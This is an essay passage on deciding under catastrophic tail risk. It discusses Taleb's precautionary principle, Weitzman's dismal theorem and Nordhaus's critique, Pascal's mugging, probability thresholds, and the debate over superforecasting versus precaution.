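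This advice reduces the need for forecasts but doesn't remove it, because protection costs money and someone must decide how much to buy. In the prologue, Taleb imagines a legislator who gets a law passed requiring locked, bulletproof cockpit doors from September 10, 2001. The law would have prevented the next day's attacks, but voters might have thrown the legislator out for wasting money. Taleb tells the story to show how little credit people get for prevention. It also shows how hard it is to choose what to prevent, since many other attacks were conceivable and no legislature could have paid to prevent them all.

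### Precaution against ruin

Some losses are too large to clip. For these, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that anyone who wants to take an action with a suspected risk of severe global harm should first show that it is nearly certain to be safe. They apply the principle only to *ruin*, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, such as human extinction. They would use it to severely restrict genetically modified crops, but they consider the possible harm from nuclear energy more limited and better understood.

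One of their arguments is that a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but the same reasoning makes the next such gamble acceptable too. After 10,000 of them the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is above 99%. This assumes the risks don't shrink. If each gamble were half as risky as the one before, the total chance of ruin would stay below 1 in 5,000. The argument therefore supports limiting the total risk better than it supports banning every gamble.

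Their other argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Any positive probability of ruin then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But a ban can also have a tiny chance of leading to ruin. For example, a banned crop might have prevented a famine that ends in global collapse. Planting the crop and banning it then both have infinite expected harm, so the principle forbids both. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, raises a similar problem about global warming, since remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering carry their own risks of extreme harm.

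Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis by treating some risks as practically zero, such as the natural variations that the Earth has survived for billions of years. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about probability. Weitzman reasoned similarly but reached a different view of genetically modified crops. Countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, so he thought an artificial one was unlikely to take over in the wild, and he worried much more about the climate. He and Taleb both take heavy tails seriously but disagree about what counts as evidence that a catastrophe is improbable.

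### Does every choice imply a probability?

The LessWrong glossary holds that every decision about preparing implies a probability. On that view, a trader who refuses to pay a fee of 1 is acting as if a black swan has a probability below 1 in 10,000. But the refusal gives only an upper limit, and several choices by the same person may not fit any single probability.

Some economists and philosophers accept this and use *imprecise probabilities*, keeping the whole range, here from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) mentions several rules for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. One, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, is to judge each option by its worst expected result across the range.

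Suppose the insurance is a ticket that pays 10,000 if the swan is black. While the trader owes that amount, her worst expected result without the ticket is a loss of 1,000, so she would pay up to 1,000 for it. If she owed nothing, she would judge the same ticket by the estimate of 1 in 20,000, which makes it worth 0.5, so she would not pay even 1. Someone who maximizes expected money with a single probability would pay the same amount for the ticket in both cases.

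The rule accounts for her ignorance, but its result depends only on the ends of the range. If somebody persuades her to include an estimate of 1 in 2, the most she would pay rises from 1,000 to 5,000, however weak the case for that estimate. A more permissive rule allows either choice whenever the estimates in the range disagree. This gives a single extreme estimate less influence, but it doesn't settle whether she should pay a fee of 1.

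### The dismal theorem

The trader knows the most she could lose. Weitzman studied a harder case, in which the possible damage has no known limit and people must estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary. His *dismal theorem* shows that the expected loss can then be infinite.

Suppose economic growth over the next two centuries follows a bell curve with a known average, and ten past observations suggest a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. If the spread were certain to be 1, a result six units below average would have a probability of about 1 in a billion. But the spread might really be 2, and the result would then be only three standard deviations below average. Averaging over all possible spreads, with a standard prior, raises the probability to about 1 in 15,000. This averaging turns the bell curve into a *Student-t distribution*, whose tail follows a power law. More data make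 the tail thinner, but it remains a power law for any finite number of observations.

The theorem also depends on how valuable a little extra consumption is to people who have almost none. Economists often assume *constant relative risk aversion*. With a coefficient of 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. Weitzman measures growth on a logarithmic scale, so each unit down divides consumption by about 2.7. If average growth is zero and the spread is s, the expected value of an extra unit of guaranteed future consumption, compared with a unit today, is

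e^(2s²)

For a spread of s, e^(2s²) is about 7 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2, and 5 × 10^21 when s is 5. After ten observations, the chance that the spread exceeds some large value falls about a thousandfold each time that value doubles. But doubling s raises e^(2s²) to its fourth power, which at large values far outweighs the thousandfold fall, so the average of e^(2s²) over all spreads is infinite.

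The theorem needs three main assumptions:

- Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.
- Relative risk aversion stays above zero as it falls, so an extra unit becomes more valuable without limit.
- The prior probability of a large spread falls off only as a power law.

Millner points out that an exponential prior, another common way of expressing ignorance, would give a thinner tail. In this example the infinity would remain, because e^(2s²) eventually outgrows any exponential.

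Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally, and he removes it by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from how much society values its own survival. Suppose a catastrophe that would end all life has a probability of 0.5%. Society should then give up 83% of its consumption to avoid the risk if survival is worth 1,000 times current consumption, but 33% if it is worth 100 times. The answer is now finite, but it depends on the value of survival, which nobody knows how to measure.

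### What the critics say

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) objects to the assumption that the loss becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, we should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of an impact were 10^−1,000,000. If we treat extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite.

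He also doubts that the tail is heavy enough. He found that falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 roughly follow a power law with an exponent between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, the expected value becomes infinite only if risk aversion is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. I find this less convincing, because he judges the unseen part of the tail from a record that contains national disasters but no global collapse.

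Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. If nothing we do can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they shouldn't affect our decision, however terrible they are.

Even when the first unit of guaranteed future consumption is infinitely valuable, it can be best to save only a little. Suppose future consumption has a one in a million chance of being zero and otherwise equals today's. With risk aversion of 2, the first unit saved is infinitely valuable, but the best amount to save is only about 0.6% of today's consumption, because once we have saved that much, future consumption can no longer be zero.

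Millner replies that this works only if we can guarantee that the savings will arrive, which climate policy can't do. He also shows that changes to Weitzman's model can resolve the criticisms about policy and heavy tails. He thinks the criticism of how the model values consumption near zero does hold. That leaves the ethical question of how bad a catastrophe would be, which we can't answer with statistics.

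Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he writes that he cares much more about the basic ideas than the particular mathematics. His basic idea is that we know least about extreme outcomes, and that this is a reason to take them more seriously. This seems right whenever a policy can affect those outcomes, even if the expected loss is finite.

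Nordhaus also describes a practical test. Suppose a city wants to know how far from a fault to allow buildings. It could calculate the distance needed for the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for 1,000 and 10,000 years. If the answer stays near 100 metres, the city can safely ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, any cutoff is arbitrary and the decision depends mainly on the rarest earthquakes.

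### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

People who let large enough stakes outweigh any small probability are easy to exploit. In *Pascal's mugging*, a problem that Yudkowsky named in 2007, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward. Under Cromwell's rule, you shouldn't give this promise a probability of zero. But if you give it one in a trillion, the stranger can promise something worth more than a trillion wallets, and handing yours over then has the higher expected value.

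One defence is that bigger promises are less believable. If a promise ten times as large is at most a tenth as likely to be kept, raising the offer doesn't help the stranger. That is plausible for muggers, but the rules of probability don't require it.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem doesn't depend on strangers or on expected values. In its example, God gives you a ticket on your deathbed for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then offers more swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap barely changes the risk, but after 50,000 of them your ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you almost certainly die that night.

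Any theory of how to value such gambles must therefore have one of three unattractive implications. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain good for even a tiny chance of a large enough reward. A *timid* theory sometimes rejects a slightly riskier option no matter how much better its reward is. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, and timid if there is one.

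In a summary of the paper, Tomi Francis says it would be too timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and too reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Some philosophers, including Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, propose treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This would let you refuse the mugger, according to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. It need not break Cromwell's rule, because you can keep the small probability in your beliefs, update it on new evidence and ignore it only when deciding what to do.

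The main problem with ignoring probabilities below a threshold is that the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and a warehouse could burn down from any of 50 causes, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. We would ignore every cause if we considered them separately, but the total probability of a fire is about 1 in 400, or 25 times the threshold.

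We can repair this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends. The warehouse's owner would then consider the probability of losing at least a certain amount, from any cause. But the owner still has to choose a period of time, because a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 is below the threshold but adds up to almost 5% over 1,000 years.

A threshold also makes decisions change abruptly. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, you would accept the devil's first 9,205 swaps and refuse the next one, even though it offers ten times as many years for almost the same probability. By then you would have traded a certain year of life for about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a much longer one, which most people would call reckless. If the trader ignored a probability of 1 in 20,000, she would pay nothing to protect herself against a loss of a billion.

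When a probability is poorly known, it is also unclear which estimate to compare with the threshold. The trader should ignore the black swan if she uses 1 in 20,000, but not if she uses 0.5%. Weitzman calls such cutoffs arbitrary, and objects to setting a probability to exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise.

### Better forecasts or better preparation?

In 2022, Taleb and several co-authors called research on "superforecasting" a masquerade. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that forecasting and preparing for systemic shocks are complementary. They illustrate this with hypothetical curves, roughly based on tournament results, which show how many false alarms forecasters must accept to catch a given share of real threats:

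| Real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Better forecasting lowers the false-alarm rate in each row, but which row to use depends on how cautious one decides to be. Better forecasting also helps much less when one wants to catch nearly all threats, which matters for Taleb's side. Superforecasters cut false alarms by about half when the goal is to catch half of the threats, but by only a sixteenth when the goal is to catch 99%.

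The tournaments mostly used questions about events with probabilities between 10% and 90%, so they provide little evidence about events with a probability of 1 in 20,000. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the benefit of their methods should fall towards zero as events get rarer, and say that nobody knows how quickly. But they argue that precaution also depends on probabilities, which it leaves unstated. Without some way to reject implausible stories, anyone who can describe a worst case could veto a new technology. Taleb and his co-authors had conceded that some claims about risk are frivolous, and it is hard to see how to identify those claims without judging how likely they are to be true.

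Forecasters can also help with rare events by spotting early signs of them. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A precaution that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at 10% but not at 1%. But some precautions take longer to arrange than such a warning allows. A stockpile of masks built up in earlier years would have helped even if nobody had raised the estimate.
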